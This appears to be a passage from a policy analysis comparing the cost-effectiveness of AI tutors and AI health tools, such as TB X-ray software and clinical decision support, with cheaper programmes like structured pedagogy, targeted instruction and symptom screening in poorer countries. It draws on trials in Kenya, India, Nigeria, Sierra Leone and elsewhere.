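Most of these programmes first succeeded when a charity or a research team ran them, but a ministry has to run them with its own staff and payroll, and within its own politics.

Kenya provides the clearest test. Earlier trials had found that an extra teacher on a short contract raised pupils' scores, and the government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Tessa Bold and colleagues randomly assigned 192 schools to three groups as the reform began. One group got a contract teacher through World Vision, an international charity. Another got one through the education ministry on the same terms, and the third got none. Scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools and not at all in the ministry's.

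Differences in the teachers' qualifications and background explained little of this. The ministry paid salaries late and supervised less. The teachers' union fought the reform and pressed for permanent jobs, so contracts that were supposed to depend on good work no longer looked temporary. A small pilot would never have provoked the union, so scaling up itself created part of the problem, which is more troubling than ordinary bad management.

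The trial is strong evidence about contract teachers but only a reason for caution about structured pedagogy, because structured pedagogy does not threaten anyone's job. Large state programmes can also succeed. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu recruited more than 200,000 volunteers to teach over three million children after school when the pandemic had set them back, and the Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel reports that the programme was effective and good value.

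India's attempts to have government teachers deliver targeted instruction are the most instructive case, because they failed before they succeeded. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee et al., 2017) describes them. In two states, Pratham trained teachers and supplied materials, but most teachers kept teaching the syllabus. In Haryana, the government then reserved an hour a day for the method and had supervisors practise it themselves before visiting schools. Hindi scores rose by 0.15 SD, or 0.19 LAYS, but maths scores did not improve.

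That matches the gain for government-led targeted instruction in the table and is slightly larger than the gain from the earlier remedial programme. But the government version cost about five times as much per child. So a programme can become less cost-effective even when its learning gain holds, and a ministry that checks only test scores would miss this.

Kenya's structured pedagogy programme, PRIMR, appears to have kept working after the country expanded it as Tusome. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Improving Learning Outcomes* (2019) reports better English and Swahili results in 2016 than in 2015. Comparing two years gives much weaker evidence than a trial, since other things also changed in Kenyan schools. In the table, Tusome has a bigger gain than PRIMR but a lower return per $100, which is roughly what one would hope for from a programme that had to pay its full costs.

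Across all their studies, Angrist and colleagues find that larger programmes have smaller effects. The pattern is no longer statistically significant once they allow for country or programme type, so some of the apparent shrinkage may come from governments choosing different things to run at scale. They call this analysis suggestive. In September 2026 the Centre for the Study of African Economies' *Shifting Global Education Research to Work at Scale and Improve Learning* quoted Angrist calling sustained delivery at scale in real school systems the "next frontier", which suggests the problem is not yet solved.

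The Center for Global Development's *Are Developing Countries Tackling the Learning Crisis with What Works?* found that 17 countries, with 247 million children between them, had published plans since 2020 that mention structured pedagogy or targeted instruction. Some of these countries may not have a programme, and the search missed three national targeted-instruction programmes that do exist.

### The same programme in different places

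Phone tutoring shows unusually clearly how much the setting matters. Researchers ran versions of the same programme, with text messages and calls from an instructor, in several countries. Angrist and colleagues' figures imply that it cost about $12 a child in five of these countries, so almost all the difference in value for money comes from how much children learned. The gain in learning-adjusted years of schooling (LAYS) was 0.11 in Kenya, 0.18 in Nepal, 0.27 in India, 0.57 in the Philippines and 1.11 in Uganda.

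Different tests could produce such a gap between countries, but the ranking of India, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda stayed the same when researchers used identical questions in all four. Ugandan and Kenyan officials considering phone tutoring would be right to reach different decisions, but before the trials neither could have known how well it would work in their country.

The panel also points out that a study may find no effect because the idea was bad, because a good idea was carried out poorly, or because the study was too small to detect the gain. Contract teachers in Kenya, for example, would look like a bad idea to anyone who saw only the results from the ministry's schools.

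### What the rankings leave out

Some economists think this way of choosing is too narrow. In the Center for Global Development's *Cost-Effectiveness is Not Enough. Aid Must Be Transformational*, a critic argues that trials favour what is easy to measure, and that better test scores do little for pupils who leave school and find no firms to hire them. Using a keyword search of about 3,000 completed trials, the critic found that only about a third of those in poorer countries measured outcomes directly tied to growth, such as income or productivity, though the search method makes this share rough. Roads, exports and firms' adoption of new technology rarely appear in cost-effectiveness rankings, because researchers can't run a randomised trial on a national economy.

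This is a good objection to spending a whole budget from the top of a list, but a weaker defence of any particular AI purchase. An AI tutor and structured pedagogy both aim to raise the same test scores, so both lose value if scores matter little for growth. A ministry could reasonably make the growth argument for digital infrastructure that firms and many public services would share. It would then need to explain how that growth would come about, because many bad investments are also hard to measure.

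State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is a more serious omission. The panel thinks system-wide reforms probably matter a great deal, and cites the poor Brazilian state of Ceará, where more than a decade of reform brought large gains in learning. A programme that permanently depends on a charity's staff may score well and leave the ministry no stronger. Capacity can be tested, though. The payment cards in Andhra Pradesh strengthened the state, and a randomised trial measured the benefit.

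### How demanding a comparator to use

The evidence is good enough to set a benchmark for AI, but the benchmark depends heavily on which result a ministry uses. Suppose an AI tutor costs $20 per pupil for a year, an invented price. To match Tusome's 4.9 LAYS per $100, it would have to produce 0.98 LAYS, which means raising scores by 0.78 SD, and almost nothing in education does that. To match government-led targeted instruction in India, it would need a gain of only 0.14 SD. A tutor with the 0.26 SD gain from Sierra Leone would be far less cost-effective than Tusome but much more cost-effective than the Indian programme.

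The most relevant estimate of an intervention's returns comes from a government similar to the buyer's, with public employees delivering the program and all costs included. Where no such estimate exists, reporting a range is more honest than citing the best trial result. Structured pedagogy and targeted instruction are reasonable default alternatives to AI systems because they have worked in several countries and governments have run them. Their exact returns are less certain, so a two- or threefold difference between one of them and an AI system should not settle a purchase.

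The same caution applies to the AI system. Its trial may also have relied on unusually capable staff, new devices and an enthusiastic school, which a ministry will struggle to reproduce for software just as it does for coaching. Even if the software behaves identically in every school, teachers will differ in how they find time for it. Comparing a pilot of an AI tutor with a government-run teaching programme, or a charity's best trial with a national AI rollout, favours whichever was tested under better conditions.

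## Do AI tutors beat cheaper ways of improving learning?

AI tutors usually raise test scores, at least over a few weeks. It is much less clear whether they raise scores more than spending the same money on something else would, because many trials compare AI tutors only with ordinary lessons.

### Twelve sessions in Benin City

Advocates of AI tutoring in poor countries often cite a trial in Benin City, in southern Nigeria. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a six-week after-school English programme held there in June and July 2024. First-year senior secondary pupils, typically aged 15, from nine public schools could attend up to twelve 90-minute sessions. They sat in pairs at a computer and typed questions and answers to Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, while a teacher walked around the room.

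Each session covered a topic from the national curriculum. The teacher gave the class an opening prompt to make the chatbot explain and ask questions instead of giving answers. At the end, the pupils discussed what they had learned. Teachers got three days of training and a guide for the sessions.

The researchers held a lottery among the pupils who wanted to join. The 657 selected scored 0.31 SD higher than the 671 not selected on a test that mixed English with questions about AI and digital skills. Pupils who had never used Copilot had little reason to know the answers to the AI questions, so the gain on the English questions alone, 0.24 SD (0.23 in the abstract), is a fairer measure. The most persuasive result is a gain of 0.21 SD on the schools' own English exam, which the researchers did not write and which covered much more than the six weeks' material.

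Many pupils never took the final test (36 percent of the lottery winners and 50 percent of the losers). The researchers estimated how far the missing pupils could have shifted the result, and a gain remained. But when they left out one school, Idia College, which supplied a third of the winners, the overall gain fell from 0.31 SD to 0.16. The working paper attributes this to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample mainly widens the margin of error and doesn't explain why the estimate halved.

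The lottery losers received no programme and carried on with their regular classes. The winners kept their regular classes too, and were offered up to 18 extra hours of English with a teacher in the room. Winners attended 72 percent of the sessions, or about 13 hours. The trial shows that the whole package worked, but it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the extra hours, the lesson guides or the work in pairs. In the Chinese workbook experiment, extra practice time explained most of the software's apparent benefit.

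De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with a teacher explains their result, because human tutoring does little unless groups are very small, and about 30 pupils shared each of their sessions. This is reasonable, but an extra hour of English may help pupils more in a Nigerian school than in the richer countries where researchers have mostly studied tutoring. The team recommends that a future trial include teacher tutoring without the technology.

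### The cost comparison in Nigeria

The pilot cost about $48 per pupil, and De Simone and colleagues calculate that it produced 3.2 "equivalent years of schooling" per $100. This isn't directly comparable with the average of around 3 learning-adjusted years (LAYS) per $100 for structured pedagogy and targeted instruction, because an equivalent year is a much smaller gain. A learning-adjusted year stands for 0.8 SD, while an equivalent year is what pupils learn in an ordinary year at school in a poorer country. A blog post, *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, gives that as 0.15 to 0.21 SD.

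The same English gain therefore counts as 1.5 equivalent years but only 0.3 LAYS. The pilot yields about 0.6 LAYS per $100, or 1.9 if the effect lasts through the pupils' three remaining years of school. The lower figure is a little below that of government-led targeted instruction in India (0.86) and far below that of Kenya's Tusome (4.9).

The World Bank blog post *From chalkboards to chatbots* reported that the pilot outperformed 80 percent of the education programmes tested by randomised trial in the developing world. That ranking compares the size of the gains and does not account for their cost. On language results alone, the working paper puts the pilot near the 70th percentile.

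PLANE (Partnership for Learning for All in Nigeria), a much larger Nigerian programme funded by the British government, allows a comparison of costs. It gives primary schools in three northern states Hausa-language teaching materials and trains their teachers, which is a form of structured pedagogy. The figures come from Moussa and Kim's *Cost-Benefit and Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of the PLANE Education Programme in Nigeria*. Dollar amounts for PLANE use the average 2022 exchange rate of about $1.24 to the pound.

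| | Chatbot sessions, Benin City | PLANE, northern Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 657, aged about 15 | 607,701, in primary school |
| Gain | 0.31 SD overall, 0.24 in English | 0.41 SD in literacy and numeracy |
| Cost per pupil | $48 | £22.50 (about $28) |
| Cost per SD | $155 overall, $202 in English | £54 (about $67) |
| Benefits per unit of cost | 161 to 260 | 146.5 |

PLANE bought each standard deviation for between a third and a half of what the chatbot sessions cost. (Using the abstract's 0.23 for English raises the chatbot's figure to $209.)

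This ranking is fragile. A standard deviation of English among teenagers who volunteered for a computer class is a different amount of learning from a standard deviation of early reading and arithmetic. PLANE's evaluators chose a comparison group by schools' locations rather than by lottery, a method that works only if the schools on either side of the programme's boundary are otherwise alike. Moussa and Kim work for FHI 360, which runs this part of PLANE, and the World Bank also evaluated its own pilot.

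Small pilots also cost more per pupil because they spread their start-up costs over few people. Fixed costs made up 43 percent of the Benin City budget. Without them, the program would cost about $27 per pupil, or $88 to $115 per SD. De Simone and colleagues put the marginal cost of adding one more pupil at only $9. At that price the chatbot sessions would cost $29 to $38 per SD, less than PLANE's full cost. But the researchers chose the nine schools because they already had computer labs, and a school without one would have to pay much more.

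PLANE would also be cheaper without its start-up costs. Moussa and Kim estimate that a government-run version would cost £11.50 per pupil, or £28 per SD. They expect this version to work less well, so they cut its projected earnings benefits by 36 percent, but they don't cut the learning gain used to calculate the cost per SD. Cutting that gain by the same proportion raises the cost per SD to about £43, or $54. The chatbot sessions can therefore look three times as expensive as PLANE or about half the price, depending on which costs an analyst counts.

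The chatbot has the higher benefit-cost ratios because De Simone and colleagues put a much higher value on the same amount of learning than Moussa and Kim do. De Simone and colleagues estimate that the English gain is worth $7,767 to $12,517 in lifetime earnings, or about $33,000 to $53,000 per SD. Moussa and Kim's PLANE analysis values its gain at £3,301 per pupil, or about $10,000 per SD. Part of the difference is reasonable, since 15-year-olds are closer to earning a wage than primary pupils are. But De Simone and colleagues had no data on what skills earn in Nigeria, so they used Kenya's. Moussa and Kim used a Nigerian labour survey, allowed for people who would not have jobs, and took off another fifth in case the results did not carry over.

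PLANE comes out ahead by about three to one when either team's valuation is applied to both programmes and the English gain is used for the chatbot. The order reverses only because the two teams put different monetary values on learning.

### How typical the Nigerian result is

The World Bank pooled 17 estimates from six studies of AI-powered tutoring in China, Ghana, Nigeria, Türkiye and the United States. On average, about 30 sessions raised learning by 0.12 SD, well under half the headline gain in Benin City. Individual estimates ranged from a loss of 0.09 SD to a gain of 0.55 SD, and the World Bank warns that small pilots may overstate the average.

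That average also combines very different products. Six of the 17 estimates come from Saga Education, an American programme in which pupils alternate between a human tutor and practice software, and cover pupils taught between 2018 and 2020. Four more come from a 2021 study of vocabulary and reading. Most of the evidence behind the 0.12 therefore predates ChatGPT and is of little help in judging how well a tutor built on a current language model would teach.

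### Trials that gave both groups the same time

The 2025 classroom trial in Sierra Leone avoids the biggest problem with the Nigerian one. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports that researchers used a lottery to choose which half of 48 maths classes in 12 schools would use the Gemini chatbot. Those classes used it in two of their four weekly lessons, so AI replaced ordinary teaching and added no hours. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the test and scored it without knowing which pupils had used AI.

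The 0.26 SD gain in Sierra Leone is uncertain, with plausible values from 0.03 to 0.49. Each hour with the chatbot there added about 0.016 SD compared with an ordinary lesson, while each hour in Benin City, Nigeria, added about 0.02 SD compared with no lesson. The subjects and tests differ, but the similar hourly gains are some evidence that extra lesson time did not produce all of the gain in Nigeria.

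The Sierra Leone trial does not isolate the chatbot's effect, because teachers in the AI classes followed a set sequence in which they introduced the objectives, had pupils work in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. Google credits the teachers' part as well as the software. Structured pedagogy also gives teachers a set sequence, and it needs no tablets.

Pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The gain was about 0.2 SD larger for each standard deviation a pupil started above the average, and smaller by the same amount for each one below. A pupil who started one standard deviation below the average would therefore have gained only about 0.06 SD. Stronger pupils and those from better-off families also gained more from the Benin City sessions.

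*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI tutor, with 13- to 15-year-olds in England preparing for GCSEs, the exams pupils there take at 16. Half the pupils did a half-hour Medly science activity each week for four weeks. The others spent the same half hour revising the same topic however they liked, with printed notes, the BBC's revision pages or other software. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher after about two hours of use.

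Harrison and colleagues call this finding preliminary. Of the 929 pupils who began, 31 percent did not finish, and more of the dropouts came from the revision group. AI marked the tests, and the pupils' own teachers could change the marks. The comparison also somewhat favours Medly, because its pupils had a set task while the others had to organise themselves. A printed worksheet with set questions and feedback would have been a tougher comparison and cost very little.

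Results at university level are also encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who could use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher on another a week later. The gains faded for the few who had the chatbot write for them. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) followed 7,200 students over three semesters and found better results in supervised exams when instructors designed the AI tools for their own courses. Undergraduates can read well and usually own a laptop, so these results are weak evidence about primary schools.

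### Against human tutors

The case for AI is strongest when the alternative is a human tutor. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the British maths platform Eedi, reports a trial with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or an online chat. In some chats a human tutor wrote the messages, and in others an AI model drafted them and a human tutor approved or edited each one.

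Pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2 percent of the time after a chat with the supervised AI, 60.7 percent after a chat with a human tutor, and 56.2 percent after a hint. The AI's lead over the human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead, but the AI was very unlikely to be much worse.

This test paired AI with a human tutor, who must be paid to read every message. The savings would come from one tutor handling several chats at once, which 14 of the 17 tutors named as the AI's most useful feature. Still, the tutors approved about three quarters of the AI's messages with trivial changes or none, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

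*StudentBench* (2026) tested AI tutors without a human supervisor. It randomly assigned students to AI tutoring, human tutoring or neither before a practice test for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate school. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. The analysis left out students who made little effort, rushed or kept switching to other browser tabs. Excluding them is a sensible way to measure how well a tutor teaches, but schools have to teach such students too.

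AI tutors can be far better value than human tutors even when pupils gain much less from them. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes that intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year, for an average gain of about 0.3 SD. At $3,000 per pupil, that is $10,000 per SD. In the paper's own trial, an AI tutoring programme cost roughly $15 per pupil a year and produced a gain of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, or about $190 to $250 per SD.

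Governments in rich countries do choose between human and AI tutors, as England's have with tutoring for disadvantaged pupils. But a Nigerian education ministry would never spend $3,000 a year on a tutor for each pupil, so showing that AI costs less than that doesn't help it choose between AI and lesson plans that cost a few dollars.

### Against books, hints and ordinary software

Several trials compare AI with something cheap, with mixed results. In the British trial, the supervised AI beat pre-written hints by ten percentage points on the next topic. But showing a hint to another pupil costs almost nothing, while the AI's result depended on an expert reading every message.

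Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in Turkish high-school maths classes. Some pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with a version that gave teacher-written hints instead of solutions. Both groups did better on the practice problems than pupils without AI. But when they sat an exam without the chatbots, pupils who had used the ordinary one did worse than those who had practised without AI, probably because they had copied answers. The World Bank puts the loss at 0.09 standard deviations. The version with hints largely avoided this harm, but pupils who used it did no better on the exam than those without AI.

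Oreopoulos and Low ran what they believe is the largest and longest trial of AI tutoring in public schools, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, between 2024 and 2026. Pupils who were behind in maths already attended short daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, they spent those sessions on Khan Academy, a free practice website, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual sessions, with teacher-led practice, worksheets and workbooks, and in 14 of the 18 schools some other maths software without an AI tutor.

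Khanmigo was therefore compared with a realistic and fairly cheap alternative, and it did slightly better. The grades that used it gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year, and the estimated gain for pupils who took part for the whole second year was 0.14 SD. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. In an earlier study of Khan Academy without AI, the gain per hour was 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 SD in the classes that used it best. The AI may have added nothing, but the trial can't rule out a small effect because it had no group that used Khan Academy alone.

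Nearly all pupils tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercises where they had made a mistake. Just 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on ready-made prompts, or "idk". Khan Academy's leaders have acknowledged that for most pupils the tutor was "a non-event", and the organisation redesigned it in 2026 to start conversations itself.

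Newer language models may explain maths better, but that does not help pupils who never use them. Better design in newer versions may be enough to get pupils to use them, or pupils may need a teacher's attention, which is expensive.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the AI itself by giving more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in the same county the same maths software, with AI help for only some of them. Pupils with AI worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but they recovered from mistakes in fewer tries. On a test a week later, the most encouraging gains came when the software also required pupils to master one exercise before starting the next. These gains were only marginally significant and came mostly from material the pupils had practised. The AI seems to add something, but much less than a buyer would expect from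 the 0.31 SD gain in Benin City.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year of their sessions in Nigeria would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD, assuming that each extra day adds as much as the one before. Tennessee's pupils had a full year and gained less than 0.1 SD. Nigerian pupils have more to gain from extra teaching, so their gain could well be larger. Even so, no programme in Angrist and colleagues' rankings gives much reason to expect a gain above 1 SD in a year, and officials should not budget for one.

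### Comparisons that remain untested

None of these trials compares an AI tutor with structured pedagogy or targeted instruction, and none in a poor country gives the comparison group a workbook and the same extra hours. These are the alternatives a ministry with little money would most plausibly buy. The results so far give some reason to expect that AI tutors would beat them and some reason to expect that they wouldn't.

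AI has an advantage in secondary schools. Most of the evidence for targeted instruction comes from primary schools, where a volunteer can teach basic reading and subtraction. De Simone and colleagues point out that older pupils need teachers with specialised knowledge, who are scarce in Sub-Saharan Africa. A 15-year-old who needs help with essay writing may have no cheap alternative, so a chatbot that already covers the subject could be the best buy by default.

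Targeted instruction is probably a better choice than an AI tutor for young children who can't yet read. A typed conversation is little use to them, and the pupils who were furthest behind gained least from AI in both Nigeria and Sierra Leone. Targeted instruction is designed for those pupils. A ministry that cares most about them should ask how much an AI tutor helped the weakest pupils, because the average gain can be good even when theirs is close to zero.

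AI could also improve the cheaper programmes. Oreopoulos and Low cite an American trial in which human tutors received suggestions from a language model while tutoring. Their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the least experienced tutors improved most, which is promising for countries that rely on volunteers or new teachers. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, are evaluating an AI lesson planner for maths teachers in low-income public secondary schools in Bogotá, Colombia. The tool is meant to help them teach pupils of different levels in one class, which is close to the aim of targeted instruction, and only the teacher needs a device.

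Eedi's *Launched* announces a larger British trial, with 1,525 pupils in four groups and 12 weeks of lessons, which should show whether the first result holds beyond 165 pupils. For poorer countries, the most useful addition would be a third group in a trial like the one in Benin City, with the same teachers, lesson topics and 18 hours after school, but a printed workbook instead of Copilot. If those pupils also gained 0.24 SD in English, the schools would not need the computers.

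## Do AI tools in health care beat cheaper care?

Researchers have compared one kind of medical AI, software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, with several cheaper alternatives, but nobody has yet compared an AI tutor with the lesson plans or workbooks that a poor ministry might buy instead. In India the X-ray software replaced a radiologist and cost about a third as much. In Nigeria health teams used it alongside a few questions about symptoms, and each extra case they found cost about three times as much as a case found by asking questions alone.

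Tuberculosis is curable with drugs but kills more than a million people a year. Health services screen for it by checking many people quickly and sending those who might be ill for a laboratory test of the mucus they cough up. The World Bank notes that in 2021 the World Health Organization recommended software as an alternative to human X-ray readers, with caveats about cost and infrastructure.

### How accuracy affects cost

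Sensitivity is the share of ill people that a screening method flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people that it clears. Low sensitivity leaves ill people untreated, while low specificity adds the cost of follow-up tests for healthy people. Most people screened are healthy, so specificity often has the bigger effect on cost.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis, and a screening method has 90 percent sensitivity and 50 percent specificity. It would flag 18 ill people and 490 healthy ones. Giving each of them a $12 follow-up test would cost about $6,100, or $339 for each case found. With 70 percent specificity, the method would flag only 294 healthy people, and the cost per case would fall to $208. Raising sensitivity to 95 percent instead would find one more ill person and add $12 to the total cost.

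The software gives each X-ray a score, and the buyer can choose the cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more cases but also flags more healthy people. In the Nigerian programme, a cut-off of 0.30 led to 738 tests and found 81 cases, while a cut-off of 0.50 led to 424 tests and found 76 cases.

### Replacing a radiologist in India

In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of AI-assisted chest X-ray interpretation tools for TB screening*, Raval, Parmar and colleagues (2025) assessed two products, qXR and Genki, for the Indian government, using records from public facilities in the state of Maharashtra and the city of Chennai. A radiologist's reading cost 100 rupees ($1.21), compared with 30 rupees ($0.36) for qXR and 22 rupees ($0.26) for Genki. The facilities already took X-rays, so the software replaced only the reading.

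The assessment also reports much better specificity for the software, about 68 percent against 50 percent for radiologists, at similar sensitivity, but those averages come from different sets of studies. In the only group for which it reports results for both, 1,032 people, qXR cleared 48.7 percent of healthy people and the human reader 42.2 percent at equal sensitivity. Among the 1,000 people in the example above, that smaller lead would still avoid about 64 tests, worth roughly $760, while the cheaper reading would save about $850.

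The assessment's headline number, a saving of 9,865 rupees per "interpreted case", is not reliable. It comes from comparing the total cost for 6,281 people screened with qXR to the total for 2,731 people screened by radiologists. By the same method, Genki seems to cost more than radiologists because it read 93,486 X-rays, even though it was the cheapest per reading. The cost per reading is much more reliable. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence-assisted chest X-ray for tuberculosis case finding*, repeats the qXR number as a saving per case detected.

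The cost per X-ray also depends on volume, because Genki costs about 283,000 rupees a year at each centre however many X-rays it reads. The six centres that used it averaged around 15,600 X-rays a year. A centre with 2,731 would pay about 104 rupees for each, which is no cheaper than having the radiologist read it. qXR, which charges per scan, would suit a small clinic better.

The radiologist's 100 rupees is mostly salary that the state will go on paying, so the gain depends on how the radiologist uses the 55 or so minutes a day that the software frees. India has about one radiologist per 100,000 people, so there is probably plenty of useful work to do.

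Reading X-rays more cheaply with AI does not make the whole screening programme much cheaper. The 2026 review cites an American-funded analysis in the Philippines that put X-ray screening at 43,376 pesos per DALY averted with AI and 47,667 with human readers, a difference of 9 percent. This makes AI the better choice for a country that has already decided to screen with X-rays, but it doesn't show that X-ray screening is better value than bed nets or vaccination.

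### Adding software to questions in Nigeria

Many poor countries have hardly any radiologists for AI to replace. The World Bank counts fewer than 1,000 in all low-income countries combined. The realistic alternative to AI there is a health worker who asks about coughing, fever, night sweats and weight loss.

Garg, John and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, costed 66 lung health camps for nomadic communities in north-eastern Nigeria. The teams asked 5,297 people about symptoms and offered them a portable X-ray, which the AI software qXR then scored. Because everyone went through both steps, Garg and colleagues could work out what the camps would have found and cost under each rule for choosing whom to test.

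| Who should get a lab test | People flagged | People tested | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a cough of two weeks or more | 1,056 | 394 | 34 | $40,740 | $1,198 |
| Anyone with any symptom | 3,083 | 906 | 77 | $48,939 | $636 |
| Anyone with an AI score of 0.30 or more | 769 | 738 | 81 | $61,424 | $758 |
| Anyone with any symptom or that AI score | 3,205 | 1,021 | 85 | $65,704 | $773 |

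Asking about more symptoms was the best value. Replacing the long-cough rule with the any-symptom rule found 43 more cases at $191 each. Adding the X-ray machine and software to the any-symptom rule found eight more cases for $16,765, or $2,096 each. Garg and colleagues conclude that X-rays with AI detect more cases at a lower cost per case than traditional symptom screening, but that is true only when compared with the long-cough rule.

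Whether $2,096 is too much depends on how much health is gained by finding an extra case. At the two displacement prices in Rao and colleagues' example, $500 and $200 per DALY, finding a case would have to avert about 4 or 10 DALYs to justify the cost. Finding a young adult who would otherwise have died untreated averts far more than that. Finding someone who would have gone to a clinic two months later averts much less, not counting the people they might have infected in the meantime. The camps' records don't show which kind of patient the eight were.

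The camps may also have been an unusually poor setting for the software. Only about 10 percent of the cases it flagged had no symptoms, compared with 36 percent of people with tuberculosis in Nigeria's national survey. Garg and colleagues calculate that choosing people by AI score alone becomes cheaper per case than the any-symptom rule once about 30 percent of cases have no symptoms. Using the AI score alone could therefore be cheaper per case in a programme for the general population.

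The any-symptom rule was also cheap partly because most people it flagged never got a test, many because they could not cough up a usable sample. Testing the other 2,177 at about $14 each would have added about $30,000 and made it the most expensive of the four rules. For the rule to match the AI score's cost per case, the untested people would have had to include nearly 30 more cases. If newer swab tests make samples easier to collect, more people with symptoms will get tested, and a method that flags few healthy people will be worth more.

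Results differ with other comparators. Garg and colleagues cite a study in Brazilian prisons in which an early version of another product cost more and missed more cases than giving the lab test to every prisoner who could produce a sample. They also cite a randomised trial in Malawi in which patients with symptoms started treatment sooner with computer-read X-rays, but the X-rays were not cost-effective within the trial's eight weeks.

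### Advice from language models

Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can advise health workers on diagnosis and treatment. In much of Africa these workers are not doctors, and good advice for a few cents could help them a lot. Kenya's clinical officers and Nigeria's community health extension workers, for example, train for three years.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an early study by OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, covered 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinical officers had an AI assistant.

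*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same clinics that measured what happened to patients. Between April and July 2025, 52 of 103 clinical officers had the assistant, which read their notes during visits and commented without being asked. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the assistant, but that could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

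Reviewers more often rated the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when officers had the assistant, but these officers did no better on specific checks such as correct use of antibiotics or treatment of high blood pressure. An expert panel judged 92 percent of a sample of 1,000 serious alerts from the assistant to be safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only about a fifth of them.

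The assistant's low price keeps it in contention. The model cost $0.04 per patient, and a typical visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient, although Agweyu and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. If the best estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, the model's fees come to $8 for each failure avoided. When the added cost is that small, even a slight benefit justifies the purchase, but this trial was too small to detect one.

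Four cents doesn't cover the tool's lifetime cost. Penda already had computers, electronic records and staff to maintain them, which a public clinic with paper files would have to pay for first. Such a clinic might also gain more, because Penda audits its care regularly and had less to improve.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, found a weakness in the way most earlier studies judged this kind of advice. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which. (Staff never used the AI's advice for treatment, so the study can't show effects on health.)

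The doctors found a missing diagnosis in about 43 percent of the plans, and the model's feedback did not change that share. The feedback cut the share of plans with a missing medicine by 2.5 percentage points, from 38 percent, and raised the number of tests that doctors judged unhelpful from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The health workers still said it helped them give better care in 95 percent of visits. They adopted about a third of its suggestions, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's.

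Academic doctors who had only read the notes for 59 of these patients rated the AI-assisted plans clearly better, but the doctors who had treated those patients saw no significant improvement. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics may have known more about long-term risks, or that the treating doctors had a better idea of what each patient would actually do. A study that grades only written answers may therefore overstate the benefit to patients. This is a reason for caution about the finding in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) that models gave better-rated answers than Rwandan clinicians at less than a five-hundredth of the cost per response.

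These models are old. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since overtaken, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to do better. But part of the problem is the information the model receives. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the symptoms that the doctor had noted, its feedback improved, though only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and doctors. A better model might help more by prompting the health worker to ask the right questions, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

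In Nigeria, the alternative to an AI tool might be a doctor. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which posting one extra doctor to a public clinic improved care and patients' health. A doctor costs vastly more than a software subscription and is much harder to find, and no one has compared the health gained per dollar from each. They conclude that such AI support is "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That seems right for a ministry that would have to build the computer systems first, but less obviously right for a chain like Penda.

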